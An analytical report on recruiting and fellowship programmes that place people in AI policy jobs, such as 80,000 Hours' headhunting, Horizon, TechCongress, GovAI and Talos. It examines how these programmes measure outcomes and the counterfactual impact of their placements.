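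Meeting the legal test doesn't guarantee that people know how their data is being used. 80,000 Hours seems to recognise this, since it wants the person in charge of the database to be able to say where each record came from, what permission covers it, and whether the team would be comfortable explaining its use to the candidate. It lists a better framework for these questions as a first-year goal, which suggests that the present one has gaps. It also aims to add more "shareable" candidates, so it presumably holds records that it can't pass to employers.

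*Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* proposes a platform where candidates choose what and how much to upload about themselves, and a language model searches it for recruiters. This would largely solve the problem of consent. But it would miss people who aren't thinking about a new job, such as the export-control official, and they are the people an employer most needs a headhunter to find. 80,000 Hours could keep a minimal record of such people from public sources and ask their permission before adding anything private, though this would slow its searches.

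A shared database can also protect privacy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's recruiters received at least five requests a month from other organisations for the names of good candidates, and often made as many themselves. *Gaps and opportunities in the EA talent and recruiting* points out that a single service would let candidates give permission once, with clear expectations, instead of recruiters exchanging names informally.

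It also warns that a central service would make mistakes more harmful. A person whom one institute misjudges can apply to the next, but a bad note in a shared database could hurt her chances at all of them. Candidates may avoid the service if they fear this, even if it never happens. 80,000 Hours reduces the risk by leaving assessment to employers. The risk will grow if 80,000 Hours starts to record other people's opinions of candidates' work, which it hopes to do with permission.

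### Executive search and other recruiters

An executive search firm usually gets a job description from an employer, identifies people who do similar work, approaches people who aren't looking for a job, and helps to persuade and assess them. The employer pays a fee, commonly about a third of the job's first-year salary. 80,000 Hours does the first part of this process, and its donors pay for it.

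A headhunter in London who earns £84,000 to £109,000 and runs five searches a week for 45 weeks completes 225 a year, at a salary cost of £370 to £480 each. If 5 per cent of searches lead to a placement, the salary cost per placement is roughly £7,500 to £9,700. This estimate leaves out managers, software and the database, and may overstate output. It implies about 11 placements a year for each headhunter, whereas a new recruit is expected, according to the advert, to have helped place only "multiple people" in the first year.

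A search firm would charge about £25,000 to fill a job that pays £75,000, but it would do much more than 80,000 Hours and would normally continue until the employer hired someone. The comparison therefore favours 80,000 Hours only where the employer can do the rest of the work itself, which a small policy group may not be able to do.

The strongest argument for a shared service is that many employers can benefit from the time it spends getting to know each candidate. *Gaps and opportunities in the EA talent and recruiting* explains that a busy recruiter at a single institute has little reason to spend an hour with an unknown candidate who probably won't fit any of its current jobs. A headhunter with 79 clients is much more likely to know of a job that fits. However, the clients compete for the same people, so a list that leads a good researcher to move from one AI policy institute to another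 helps the second but hurts the first.

Impact Ops, which provides finance, recruitment and other services to non-profits, offers more of a search firm's services. According to its June 2026 job advert, *Senior Recruitment Specialist*, its recruiters approach candidates, including leaders in policy, and design the tests and interviews employers use to assess them. They also compare non-profits' pay with offers from the leading AI companies. The advert says that most strong candidates in the field aren't looking for a job, so persuading them is an important part of the work.

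Other groups do some recruiting alongside their main activities. The 2022 survey of recruiters found that many local effective altruism groups kept their own lists of people and answered requests from employers. It also found that Nonlinear, a non-profit, was setting up a hiring agency that would begin with operations staff at small organisations. It named no recruiter that specialised in policy jobs. Some newer services screen applications that employers have already received.

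## Fellowships that place people in policy offices

In a placement fellowship, a charity selects people, trains them, and pays them to work for a fixed term in a government office, a legislature or a think tank. The charity thus takes on much of the burden of finding a salary and deciding whether the person is worth the risk, which a headhunter who recommends a good candidate leaves to the employer.

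Career guides and job boards often send readers to fellowships because of the slow government hiring and low pay that Founders Pledge described. In *Governance of AI*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Felt and Pan (2026) add that the US government struggles both to attract and to keep AI specialists. By April 2026, federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, so they need people who can buy and check these systems as well as people who can write rules for companies.

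A fellowship eases the pay problem for a while, because the charity sets the salary and the host office doesn't have to fund it. Fellowships are also easy to recommend, since one application can lead to dozens of offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service promotes competing fellowships as well as its own. Its *Emerging Tech Policy Careers* (2025), a podcast version of its written guides, has episodes on TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and on the much broader science fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

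### The Horizon Fellowship, step by step

Applications for Horizon's 2027 round closed on 30 August 2026. According to the notice from Binghamton University, applicants had to choose between the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Fellows need at least three years of relevant work or a PhD. Junior fellows have less experience and can go only to think tanks. A new senior level is for people with about twelve years of work experience, including extensive leadership.

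Applicants don't need a background in policy, but they do need to show that they know their technology, whether from a job, a degree, research or serious independent study. For the 2024 round, they also needed the right to work in the United States without an employer's sponsorship, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the EA Forum.

Selection takes about three months. The application form for the 2026 round asked for a two-page CV and answers of up to 200 words on applicants' motives and experience, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a website that advertises scholarships and fellowships. People who passed this stage took a short work test and had several interviews. Horizon promised to grade written material without seeing names and to pay people for the test. Blind grading helps applicants from obscure universities reach the interviews, but interviewers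 could still be biased against them. In the current round Horizon also checks references, and it plans to make most offers by the end of November.

Training runs part-time and online from January to March, so the data scientist can keep her job. She learns how the federal government works and practises writing memos and analysing policy. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where she meets dozens of people who work on technology policy.

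In April and May she looks for a host. She decides which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces her, comments on her applications and prepares her for interviews. Advisers at 80,000 Hours usually don't provide this practical coaching. Horizon says most fellows receive more than one offer. She probably won't have to resign from her old job until she has accepted an offer, which makes the change much less risky for someone with a mortgage or a family.

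Placements usually start in the summer and last twelve months for fellows and senior fellows and six for junior fellows. Some people get a second term, so the longest stay is two years. Horizon pays the participants, while the host supervises them and decides what they work on. Critics object to this arrangement when the host is a congressional office.

For the 2026 cohort, Horizon offered fellows $113,000 a year and junior fellows the equivalent of $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care. The 2027 rates are $130,000 and $78,000, with $17,000 in place of benefits, and senior fellows will get at least $190,000. Everyone in the 2027 round also gets $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 to move to Washington. A fellow will therefore cost about $150,000 a year, not counting selection, training and Horizon's own staff. Pay rose by 15 per cent for fellows and 4 per cent for junior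 fellows, and Horizon added the senior level, which suggests that it is competing harder for experienced people.

The data scientist will have to find a permanent job before her term ends. By then she will have references, colleagues who know her work, and a network of more than 100 current and former fellows. But her host may have no vacancy, and if she wants to stay in government she will face the slow hiring process that the fellowship let her avoid. A second term would mainly give her more time to look. Think tanks can hire her more easily if they have the money.

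Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is a separate scheme for people who already have government or policy experience. It places them in the executive branch as soon as possible, without months of training. Applications closed on 22 July 2026.

### What Horizon's figures count

In a January job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022 and that it was training another 35, its largest cohort so far. It also said the fellowship had helped "100+" experts into important roles, a figure that probably includes the 35 who hadn't started yet. Both totals cover biotechnology and other subjects as well as AI, so fewer people were placed in AI policy.

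The same advert claims a "100% placement rate", as does the call for applications that Opportunity Desk published in 2025. The rate covers only people whom Horizon has already selected. Horizon's adverts don't include the number of applicants, but if, for example, 700 people applied for 35 places and all 35 selected found a host, the placement rate would be 100 per cent, although only 5 per cent of applicants had been placed.

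The rate helps someone with a new offer judge whether they can count on finding a host. It also shows that Horizon chooses people whom policy offices are willing to take. But the offices get a trained specialist whose salary someone else pays, so accepting a fellow is a much easier decision than hiring one. A perfect rate could also mean that Horizon is too cautious, since it might do more good by taking more chances on unusual candidates, even if it placed only 90 per cent of them. The notice for 2027 gives a matching rate of "nearly 100%", so at least one fellow has presumably failed to find a host.

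The figure for what fellows do afterwards is more informative. According to the 2027 notice, over 90 per cent of alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Horizon doesn't say how many alumni there are or how long after the fellowship it counted them. If there were about 80, no more than seven had gone elsewhere. The category seems to include think tanks, so the share working for the government could be much lower. Even the earliest fellows finished only a few years ago, so it's too soon to know how many will make a career of policy work.

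### The Founders Pledge evaluation

Founders Pledge assessed Horizon when it had placed just over 50 fellows. The recommendation was written before Antony Blinken left office in January 2025, since it refers to him as Secretary of State. The evaluators interviewed several current and former fellows and several other people in American policy circles, all of whom thought Horizon was good at securing strong placements. The fellows all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service and that they planned to stay.

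At that time, every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge wrote that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. This caution was justified, because too few fellows had finished to predict what later ones would do, and the share of alumni that Horizon reports in policy jobs has since fallen from 100 per cent to "over 90%".

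The interviews are better evidence of the placements' quality than of their effect. A congressional staffer who has worked with several fellows can compare them with other junior colleagues. A fellow can describe how Horizon changed her plans, but she can't know for certain what she would have done without it, and she is likely to be grateful to an organisation that trained her, paid her and introduced her to her employer. Founders Pledge didn't compare fellows with similar people whom Horizon had turned down, and it doesn't say how it chose its interviewees.

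It also told donors that the work was "highly scalable". In its January 2026 advert, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said staff numbers were the biggest limit on expanding its programmes. Donations can pay for more staff, but someone has to recruit and train them, and every additional fellow needs a willing host. Even so, Horizon has more than doubled the size of its cohorts since the fellowship began.

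### The Career Accelerator

Many people who could be useful in AI policy aren't ready for a full-time placement or don't need one. A student might want an internship in Congress, while a professor might want to advise a think tank and keep her university post. Horizon launched its Career Accelerator for people like these in April 2025. The program is part-time and online, and participants find their own job, course or internship afterward.

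La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, a notice from a public affairs school in Wisconsin, describes the round that began in September 2026. Over nine months, each participant gets a mentor who works in policy, career advice from Horizon's staff, comments on applications, introductions to hiring managers, and news of unadvertised vacancies. An optional course takes up to about five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, and the rest of the program usually takes less than two hours a week.

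Participants can also ask for up to $100,000 to cover living costs during an unpaid or badly paid policy job, a course or conference, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. They don't need a job offer to apply, and Horizon decides based on how much it expects the money to help their policy careers. Unpaid internships are a common way into politics and favour people with rich parents, so a few thousand dollars could matter as much to a student as a much larger grant does to an engineer with children.

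Most grants so far have probably been well below the maximum. Horizon reported in January 2026 that it had served more than 60 people in two pilot rounds and committed about $400,000. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job advert, says Horizon had approved 15 grants. If those 15 account for the whole sum, the average was about $27,000. Horizon planned to expand to 100 to 150 participants a year and give out more than $1 million annually, enough for about 37 grants of that size.

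The two adverts give the numbers of participants and grants, but not how many participants found jobs in policy. A success rate for the programme would also be harder to interpret than the fellowship's, because the programme accepts undergraduates who are only exploring the field. If one of them took a summer internship, decided that she disliked politics and went back to chemistry, most statistics would count that as a failure, even though she had learned something useful in a single summer.

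### TechCongress

TechCongress shows that there was demand for technology experts in Congress before effective altruists took an interest. Travis Moore founded it after six years working for a Democratic member of the House. He told Roll Call, in *Trading startups for statutes*, that technology questions had been piling up on his desk and that he couldn't find experts to help. He copied the idea from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, whose fellowship brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. When he looked into the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington liked it, but most people in the technology industry doubted anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office.

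TechCongress places technologists only in Congress, usually for a year, and its fellows work on many technologies besides AI. By early 2026 it had placed 140 people, and another 16 had just started work in Republican and Democratic offices. It is older than Horizon and has placed more people in total, but its 2026 cohort is less than half the size of Horizon's.

Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, hoped to work on consumer protection but was sent to the Speaker's office. She worked on a bill to extend broadband to areas with poor service and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She said she arrived knowing only what she saw in the news. On the job, she learned that influence in Congress depends more on a member's committee, seniority and place in the leadership than on the quality of an idea. Houed later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department and then helped start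 a non-profit that aims to make government work better.

Lars Erik Schonander was already briefing congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, when he became a fellow. He felt odd recommending policies without having worked in Congress. During his year with the Senate Small Business Committee, he helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that helps small companies to commercialise research. Like some other fellows, he already worked in policy when he applied, so the fellowship didn't bring him into the field, though it may have made him much better at the work.

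Moore says that about two-thirds of graduates have moved into public service or non-profit organisations, which would be about 93 of 140 people. Some of those non-profits may have nothing to do with technology policy, but many of these people gave up careers in industry. Roll Call doesn't say what the remaining third did. Some may have gone back to companies, which would work against Moore's hope of building expertise inside Congress, though companies also benefit from engineers who know how a bill becomes law.

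### GovAI's fellowships in Britain

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a research institute in London. Its three-month fellowship differs from the American ones because fellows work at GovAI rather than in a policy office. Each fellow completes a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people in the field. In 2025, GovAI ran two rounds in Britain and its first in Washington.

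According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 81 people took part in 2025, 125 per cent more than the year before, though the director's foreword gives the number as 74. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, but the number per place fell from about 270 to about 220. These ratios are approximate because some 2025 applicants may have wanted a 2026 place and one person can apply more than once.

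GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical work on AI safety. This measure is demanding because it uses a fixed date and excludes both short contracts and useful work in neighbouring fields. GovAI has also built its first full database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to decide whom to select and how to help them.

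GovAI has a longer programme that offers direct experience of government. In 2025 it employed 15 visiting researchers for a year and arranged for some of its staff to work at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology or at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. Former visitors have moved on to places including the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft.

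GovAI expects to take about 100 people on its three-month fellowships in 2026. It has added a track for people with experience in communications, fundraising, operations and similar work, because it thinks the field urgently needs them as well as researchers. Someone who has run campaigns for a hospital charity, for example, could use the fellowship to learn about AI governance, meet possible employers and work on a practical project.

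### Talos and the European Union

Talos Network, formerly Training for Good, runs the main equivalent in Brussels. About 50 fellows a year take an eight-week online course on AI policy with weekly guest speakers, then spend a week in Brussels meeting officials, company staff and think tank researchers. Talos places only the strongest fellows with a host. It pays for these placements, which last four to six months, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that hosts some of the fellows.

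In *Support Talos AI policy placements*, an appeal to donors, Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 per cent, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Their employers include the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and RAND Europe. Giving both counts makes the figure easier to check than a percentage alone, but Talos doesn't say how long people stayed in these roles, or whether the roles could include placements that Talos itself was paying for.

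According to the appeal, €20,000 funds a six-month placement for someone junior and €50,000 funds a year for someone senior. These are the costs of adding one placement, excluding Talos's staff and training. Talos's whole budget for 2026 is €2.5 million, or about €50,000 for each of 50 fellows. If 70 per cent of them find work in the field, that comes to roughly €71,000 for each person who does. The figure for the fellowship alone should be lower, because the budget also covers a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience.

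Most of the money has come from Coefficient Giving. Talos says some government bodies can't or won't accept a fellow whose salary comes entirely from one American donor, and it was looking for €200,000 from other sources to pay for placements there. It says it isn't sure how much the source of funding matters to hosts, or whether a placement in government does more good than one in a think tank. It is also testing its belief that experienced fellows will be useful sooner than junior ones.

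As evidence of quality, Talos cites a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours in which AI safety organisations ranked it second in the world as a source of policy talent. Employers' opinions are useful, though some of those surveyed may have had Talos fellows working for them at no cost. One reader of the appeal asked whether a Talos fellow does more to reduce the risk of a catastrophe than the person the host would otherwise have hired, which can't be determined from the 70 per cent figure.

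### Comparing the results

The four programmes publish outcomes that look similar but measure different things.

| Programme | Where fellows work | Usual term | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | 6 or 12 months, renewable | Over 90% of alumni in full-time policy or government roles |
| TechCongress | Congress | About a year | About two-thirds of graduates in public service or non-profits |
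| GovAI | GovAI's own offices | 3 months | About 60% in longer-term AI governance jobs after a year |
| Talos | Think tanks, governments, international bodies | 4 to 6 months, for selected fellows | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy or safety roles |

The percentages can't be used to rank the programmes, partly because the programmes define success differently. A former fellow who takes a permanent job in technical AI safety would count as a success for Talos but not for GovAI. If she joined a housing charity, she could count for TechCongress and probably for none of the others. Horizon's fellows also have more time than GovAI's to prove themselves to an employer, so one would expect Horizon to have a higher rate even if GovAI selected and trained its fellows just as well.

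Some fellowships publish no success rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts by twelve of the more than 200 people its research fellowship has supported. One credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact". Such accounts can show how a fellowship helped someone, but even a programme with a low success rate could produce twelve satisfied fellows.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay, an outsider, tried to collect comparable data by going through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including GovAI's, Talos's and ERA's. Over 10 per cent had done another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought didn't seem very efficient. A second fellowship can mean that someone couldn't find a permanent job, but it can also make sense, for instance when a researcher who has spent three months at GovAI wants a year in a government office. The profiles include people who were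 still on their first fellowship, so the rate among those who have finished is probably higher. Clay suggested that others use the data to find out what share of alumni still work in the field one, two and three years later.

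## How many placements would have happened anyway

Horizon reports more than 80 full-time placements, Talos reports 58 alumni in AI policy or safety roles, and 80,000 Hours reports 142 placements through its job board in one year. These figures count people who used a service and then got a position, and some of them would have got one anyway. To work out what a service achieved, an evaluator has to know whether the person would have entered the field without it, whether the employer would have found someone as good, and how long the person stays. Nobody can observe the first two, and the third takes years to find out.

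### A formula with invented numbers

A simple formula combines these unknowns:

extra years of work = placements × chance that the service made the difference × gain over the next-best candidate × years in the role

If the runner-up would have done the job 70 per cent as well as the person hired, the gain is 30 per cent of the value of that person's work. Suppose a service costs £1 million and makes 100 placements. The table shows three sets of assumptions about this service, and all the numbers are invented.

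| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the service made the difference | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Gain over the next-best candidate | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Years in the role | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Extra years of work | 4 | 45 | 320 |
| Cost per extra year | £250,000 | £22,000 | £3,100 |

Any of the three columns could describe the same service with the same success stories, yet the optimistic result is 80 times the pessimistic one. Small errors also compound because the formula multiplies the assumptions together. If each of the three middle assumptions should be a third lower, the true result is about 13 extra years instead of 45.

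Multiplying the average chance that a service made the difference by the average gain over the runner-up can also overstate its effect. For example, a service might place a brilliant lawyer, who would have found her job anyway and whose runner-up was useless, and a borderline graduate, who would never have applied without help but is no better than the runner-up. The average chance that the service made the difference is 50 per cent, and the average gain over the runner-up is 50 per cent of a job's value. Multiplying the two credits the service with a quarter of a job per placement, although it achieved nothing in either case. Something like this may be common, because the strongest candidates usually have the most ways into a field.

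Some placements may have happened anyway, but later. Michael Page, a lawyer who became a policy adviser at OpenAI and then a researcher at the Georgetown think tank CSET, told 80,000 Hours that it had brought forward his move into this kind of work by about two years. If he is right, 80,000 Hours can take credit for only those two years, however long he stays. Even two years may overstate its effect, because someone who enters two years later usually has more experience.

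The person's alternative may also be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours (2019) gives the example of Caleb, a policy adviser in New Zealand's government who took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown after getting advice. He thought the chance that he would have taken that path anyway was below 50%. But he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree at home or stayed in government, still hoping to work on the same risks. The advice probably changed where he studied, so its benefit is only how much better Georgetown was than those alternatives.

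How much a placement adds also depends on which organisation is claiming credit for it. GovAI had about 220 applications for each fellowship place in 2025. If a job board sends it one more excellent applicant and she gets a place, the board's contribution is the difference between her and the person who would otherwise have had it. GovAI created the place, so it can compare her with having no fellow at all. The job board's contribution could therefore be very small even if GovAI's is large.

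### The 2018 plan-change ratings

For several years, 80,000 Hours tried to express these judgements as a single number. It counted a "significant plan change" when someone reported changing their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expecting to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do. The table combines the definitions and totals that 80,000 Hours published for 2013 to 2018.

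| Rating | Typical change | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to donate through the group Giving What We Can, or changing degree subject | 1,986 |
| 10 | Taking an entry-level policy job aimed at a pressing problem, or having roughly a 10% chance of a rated-100 change | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, or a manager at an effective altruist non-profit | 20 |
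| 1,000 | A similar change with about ten times the impact | 1 |

80,000 Hours also converted the ratings into "donor dollars", the amount a donor would have to give to achieve something equally valuable. It asked donors and researchers how much it was worth for someone to enter a rated-100 role several years sooner, and they typically answered $1 million to $3 million. It valued an average rated-1 change at about $7,000. On these figures, a rated-100 change was worth well over 100 times as much as a rated-1 change, so 80,000 Hours suggested new weights of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 points.

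With the new weights, the top 21 changes account for about 70 per cent of all the points, so the total depends mostly on whether 80,000 Hours judged about 20 people correctly. The weights also affect comparisons between programmes. In 2018, 80,000 Hours' specialist AI policy advising scored 0.3 points an hour under the old weights and 0.7 under the new ones, without any change in what the advisees did.

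Cullen O'Keefe's case shows the method at its best. O'Keefe had planned to earn money in corporate law and donate it, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer at the Centre for the Governance of AI. O'Keefe and 80,000 Hours both thought this was quite unlikely to have happened otherwise. The account includes O'Keefe's alternative plans and the steps from the advice to the job, so it is much stronger evidence than a statement that the call was helpful.

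80,000 Hours reduced the value of each case to allow for the chance that the person would have made the change anyway, then or later. The reduction could be less than 20 per cent or more than 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours accepted that any single case was uncertain, but thought the examples were convincing as a group. Looking at many cases together does average out random errors, but it doesn't help if people generally give an adviser too much credit, because then most of the errors go in the same direction.

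Neither part of the rating explicitly accounts for whom the employer would otherwise have hired. In *80,000 Hours annual review released*, a commenter on an earlier review had the vague impression that the main effective altruist organisations usually had several good candidates to choose from. If so, the people they hired added less than a rating based on those people's own careers would suggest.

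80,000 Hours also started recording cases in which it had made someone's career worse. By the end of 2018 it had found only five, but it thought it had missed others. It later described one call in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to advance their career and later regretted it because they feared it might contribute to dangerous technology. The gain in the formula is negative in such cases, and a few serious mistakes could cancel out many small successes.

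### The second interviews

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million and 27 years of full-time staff work. It estimated that it used $45,000 and 0.45 staff years for every 100 points. If a change rated 100 was worth $1 million, the benefit was more than 20 times the money spent. But 80,000 Hours knew of many criticisms of the dollar values, and valued its staff's time more than the money. It thought the median change rated 100 added at least one year of work about as effective as its staff's. One year gained for 0.45 years spent is a return of just over two to one, so if the ratings were twice as high as they should have been, the years gained would barely exceed the years spent.

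Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the highest-rated plan changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the recorded plan changes by a factor of two.

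80,000 Hours then reviewed its own records. Of the 21 career changes in the table, five that it had rated at 100 or more didn't meet its new standard. It called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019, though it was unsure how far to lower its estimates. It had too readily believed that it had changed people's careers, especially those of people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in the movement often help people change careers. It had also overlooked the experience that people would have gained if they had moved later. Its estimates of what its own staff could have achieved elsewhere were confused, which had probably made it look more cost-effective than it was.

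These findings matter for other services because 80,000 Hours had been fairly careful. It had spoken to the people behind its highest-rated changes, written case studies and reduced its estimates to allow for changes that might have happened anyway. The total still fell by half when an outsider asked more detailed questions. A fellowship that only asks its alumni whether it changed their careers has less protection against overestimating its effect, though one check doesn't justify halving every other organisation's figures.

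### The measures that replaced the ratings

80,000 Hours spent about a year of staff time in 2019 designing two new measures. For "top plan changes", staff investigate in depth the few cases that account for most of the expected value. They no longer take people at their word when they say 80,000 Hours changed their career, and they planned to ask in more detail about other influences. For "criteria-based plan changes", staff apply set criteria to many more cases, which is quicker and makes two raters more likely to agree. In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours added 12 top plan changes, removed one after re-evaluating it, and recorded 188 criteria-based changes.

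It measured the value of top plan changes in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years" (DIPYs). A DIPY is a year of work at the height of someone's career, adjusted for how much the work achieves and how far in the future it lies. This unit is closer to the formula than a dollar value is because it makes the years explicit, but estimating it requires someone to predict the whole career.

The number of DIPYs per staff member from advising varied widely from year to year, which made advising hard to compare with headhunting. A commenter on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* listed 41.5 for 2016, 10.5 for 2017, 3.6 for 2018 and 4.0 for 2019. The 2016 figure is based on only a fifth of one full-time job, so one or two successful advisees could have produced most of it.

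80,000 Hours suggested several possible reasons for its good results in 2017. It had reached a much larger audience, and its main adviser that year, Peter McIntyre, may have been unusually effective. Its advisers had also encouraged AI safety work more forcefully, and 80,000 Hours thought it had probably pushed some people too hard. If that pressure helped produce the extra plan changes, one of the best years on this measure came partly from advice 80,000 Hours regretted.

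Estimates for a given year also keep changing after it ends. In 2020, 80,000 Hours lowered its estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018 and 2019 by 20 per cent and raised its estimate for 2016 and 2017. People usually report a change of plans about a year after joining the newsletter, and take two more years on average to reach a rated-100 position. A funder will therefore have to decide on its next grant before it knows whether this year's advising worked.

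The in-depth method also has practical problems. It takes hundreds of hours, and the same rater may score a case differently on another day. 80,000 Hours' own staff ask most of the questions, so people may be reluctant to say that the help made no difference. Outsiders can't check the case studies because they contain personal details that 80,000 Hours can't publish.

By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had recorded 604 plan changes and guessed that the true number was about 2,000. It described them as major decisions that people said they might not have made without it. That is a weak standard, because someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they would have done the same thing anyway can honestly agree. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gave figures for placements and use of its services, but no new total for plan changes. The review's appendix names several people whose stories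 80,000 Hours had added to its website. One of them, Katie Hearsum, also chairs the board of the 80,000 Hours Foundation.

The missing cases probably don't cancel out the exaggerated ones. If 80,000 Hours knows of only a third of its plan changes but gives itself twice the credit it deserves for each, correcting both errors would raise its total by half, assuming the unknown cases are as valuable as the known ones. They are probably worth less on average, because people whose lives changed completely after a call seem more likely to report it than people who found an article mildly useful.

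The count also depends on how hard an organisation looks for cases. In 2018, 80,000 Hours removed several prominent invitations to its impact survey, and the number of respondents fell from 6,680 to 3,909. Rated-1 plan changes fell by almost a quarter, and 80,000 Hours thought this was mainly because it had made less effort to record them.

### Evidence from employers

Employers have less reason than a career service to exaggerate the service's effect. They can also compare candidates, whereas a newly hired researcher doesn't know who else applied. The employers that 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 traced about a fifth of their top candidates to its job board. That figure doesn't show whether those candidates would have seen the vacancy elsewhere, or how much worse the shortlist would have been without them.

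Employers can fill the second gap by comparing the person they hired with the runner-up. Before making an offer, a think tank can record how well it expects each of its two best candidates to do. The difference between those two predictions is a direct estimate of the gain in the formula. An estimate made a year later would be less reliable, because the manager would know and perhaps like the person hired.

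Estimates of a new employee's value are less useful. 80,000 Hours once asked organisations to put a value on their recent hires, and later said it should have been more sceptical of the answers. In particular, it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time hiring and managing a new person can take. The director of a policy institute with six employees may spend much of their time managing a junior recruit in the first few months.

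For headhunting, 80,000 Hours uses a stricter test, which requires that the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate and that she hadn't applied by another route. This is its best test of whether the service connected the person and the job, because the hiring manager knows whom he was considering and can look up who applied. It isn't conclusive, since the candidate might have seen the advert a week later and applied. It may also exclude some real successes, such as an applicant the manager would have rejected without the headhunter's recommendation.

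Passing the test is good reason to think the service very likely made the difference to that hire. But the test doesn't cover the runner-up or how long the new employee stays, and a researcher who moves from one AI policy institute to another can pass it without adding anyone to the field.

### Surveys of people already in the field

Surveys can capture influences that no single service records. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours cited the 2024 EA Survey, which asks people in effective altruism about their backgrounds and views. 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as "important for getting involved in EA", more than named any other factor. 34 per cent named it among the things that had most affected how much good they could do themselves, second only to personal connections. 80,000 Hours does not report how many people answered these questions.

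The figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents can name several important factors, so 59 per cent isn't 80,000 Hours' share of the credit. When an earlier EA Survey asked how people had first heard of effective altruism, 25 per cent of those who got involved in 2018 named 80,000 Hours. Someone may hear of the movement from a friend and later find the 80,000 Hours podcast important, or discover it through the website but join because of a local group.

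The question about personal impact is more relevant to careers, but respondents have to judge their own impact, and the question applies to people who earn money to donate as well as to civil servants. Neither question is specifically about AI policy. The results are good evidence that 80,000 Hours has widely influenced effective altruism, but weak evidence about how many people it has moved into government.

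Open Philanthropy's surveys focus on people working in its priority areas, so they are more relevant to jobs. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy named 80,000 Hours as one of seven organisations and individuals that seemed to have had the most impact on respondents across several measures. 80,000 Hours tied for first when respondents described in their own words what had increased their positive impact, came fourth when they chose their top four influences, and came second when they divided credit among a list of factors.

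These rankings give more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy considers more valuable. That makes sense for a funder that wants to know what influenced the people it most admires, but anyone who disagrees with Open Philanthropy about which careers matter will also disagree with the weights. Open Philanthropy later told 80,000 Hours that the organisation had influenced a similar proportion of respondents in 2020 to 2022, and probably a larger number of people.

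Both surveys rely on self-report. People remember the article that seemed to change their minds and forget the colleague who had been making the same point for months. They may also credit an organisation because they like it or belong to the same movement.

Selection also makes it hard to tell how many placements a programme caused. Suppose 300 people will get into AI policy whatever happens, and 200 of them book an advising call because they are keen and well informed. The advisers will meet 200 people who go on to succeed, even if their advice is useless. 80,000 Hours selects the people it advises, and fellowships are much more selective, so their users would do better than average without any help.

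Survivorship bias arises because the surveys reach people who are still involved. Someone who read a career guide, spent two years applying for policy jobs and then gave up is unlikely to fill in a survey of the movement, and would be excluded from a survey of people working in the field. Surveying everyone who had an advising call five years ago would reduce this bias, though the people who left would be harder to find.

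### Double counting

An invented example shows how several organisations can count the same success. Leah, an engineer, has a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who suggests she consider policy. A week later she finds the Horizon fellowship on the 80,000 Hours job board. She applies, spends a year in a Senate office and then gets a permanent job at a think tank.

The advising team can record a plan change for Leah. 80,000 Hours can also record a job board placement, because it counts fellowships as placements. Horizon can record a placement when she starts in the Senate, and later count her among its alumni working in policy. Each record is accurate, but anyone who adds them together will count Leah three or four times.

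Asking what would have happened without each organisation can count the same impact twice or not at all. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Sally makes a change worth 50 units after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. She would not have made the change without both groups, so each can truthfully claim all 50 units, and together they claim 100. If either group's help had been enough by itself, she would have made the change without the other, so neither could claim any of the 50 units.

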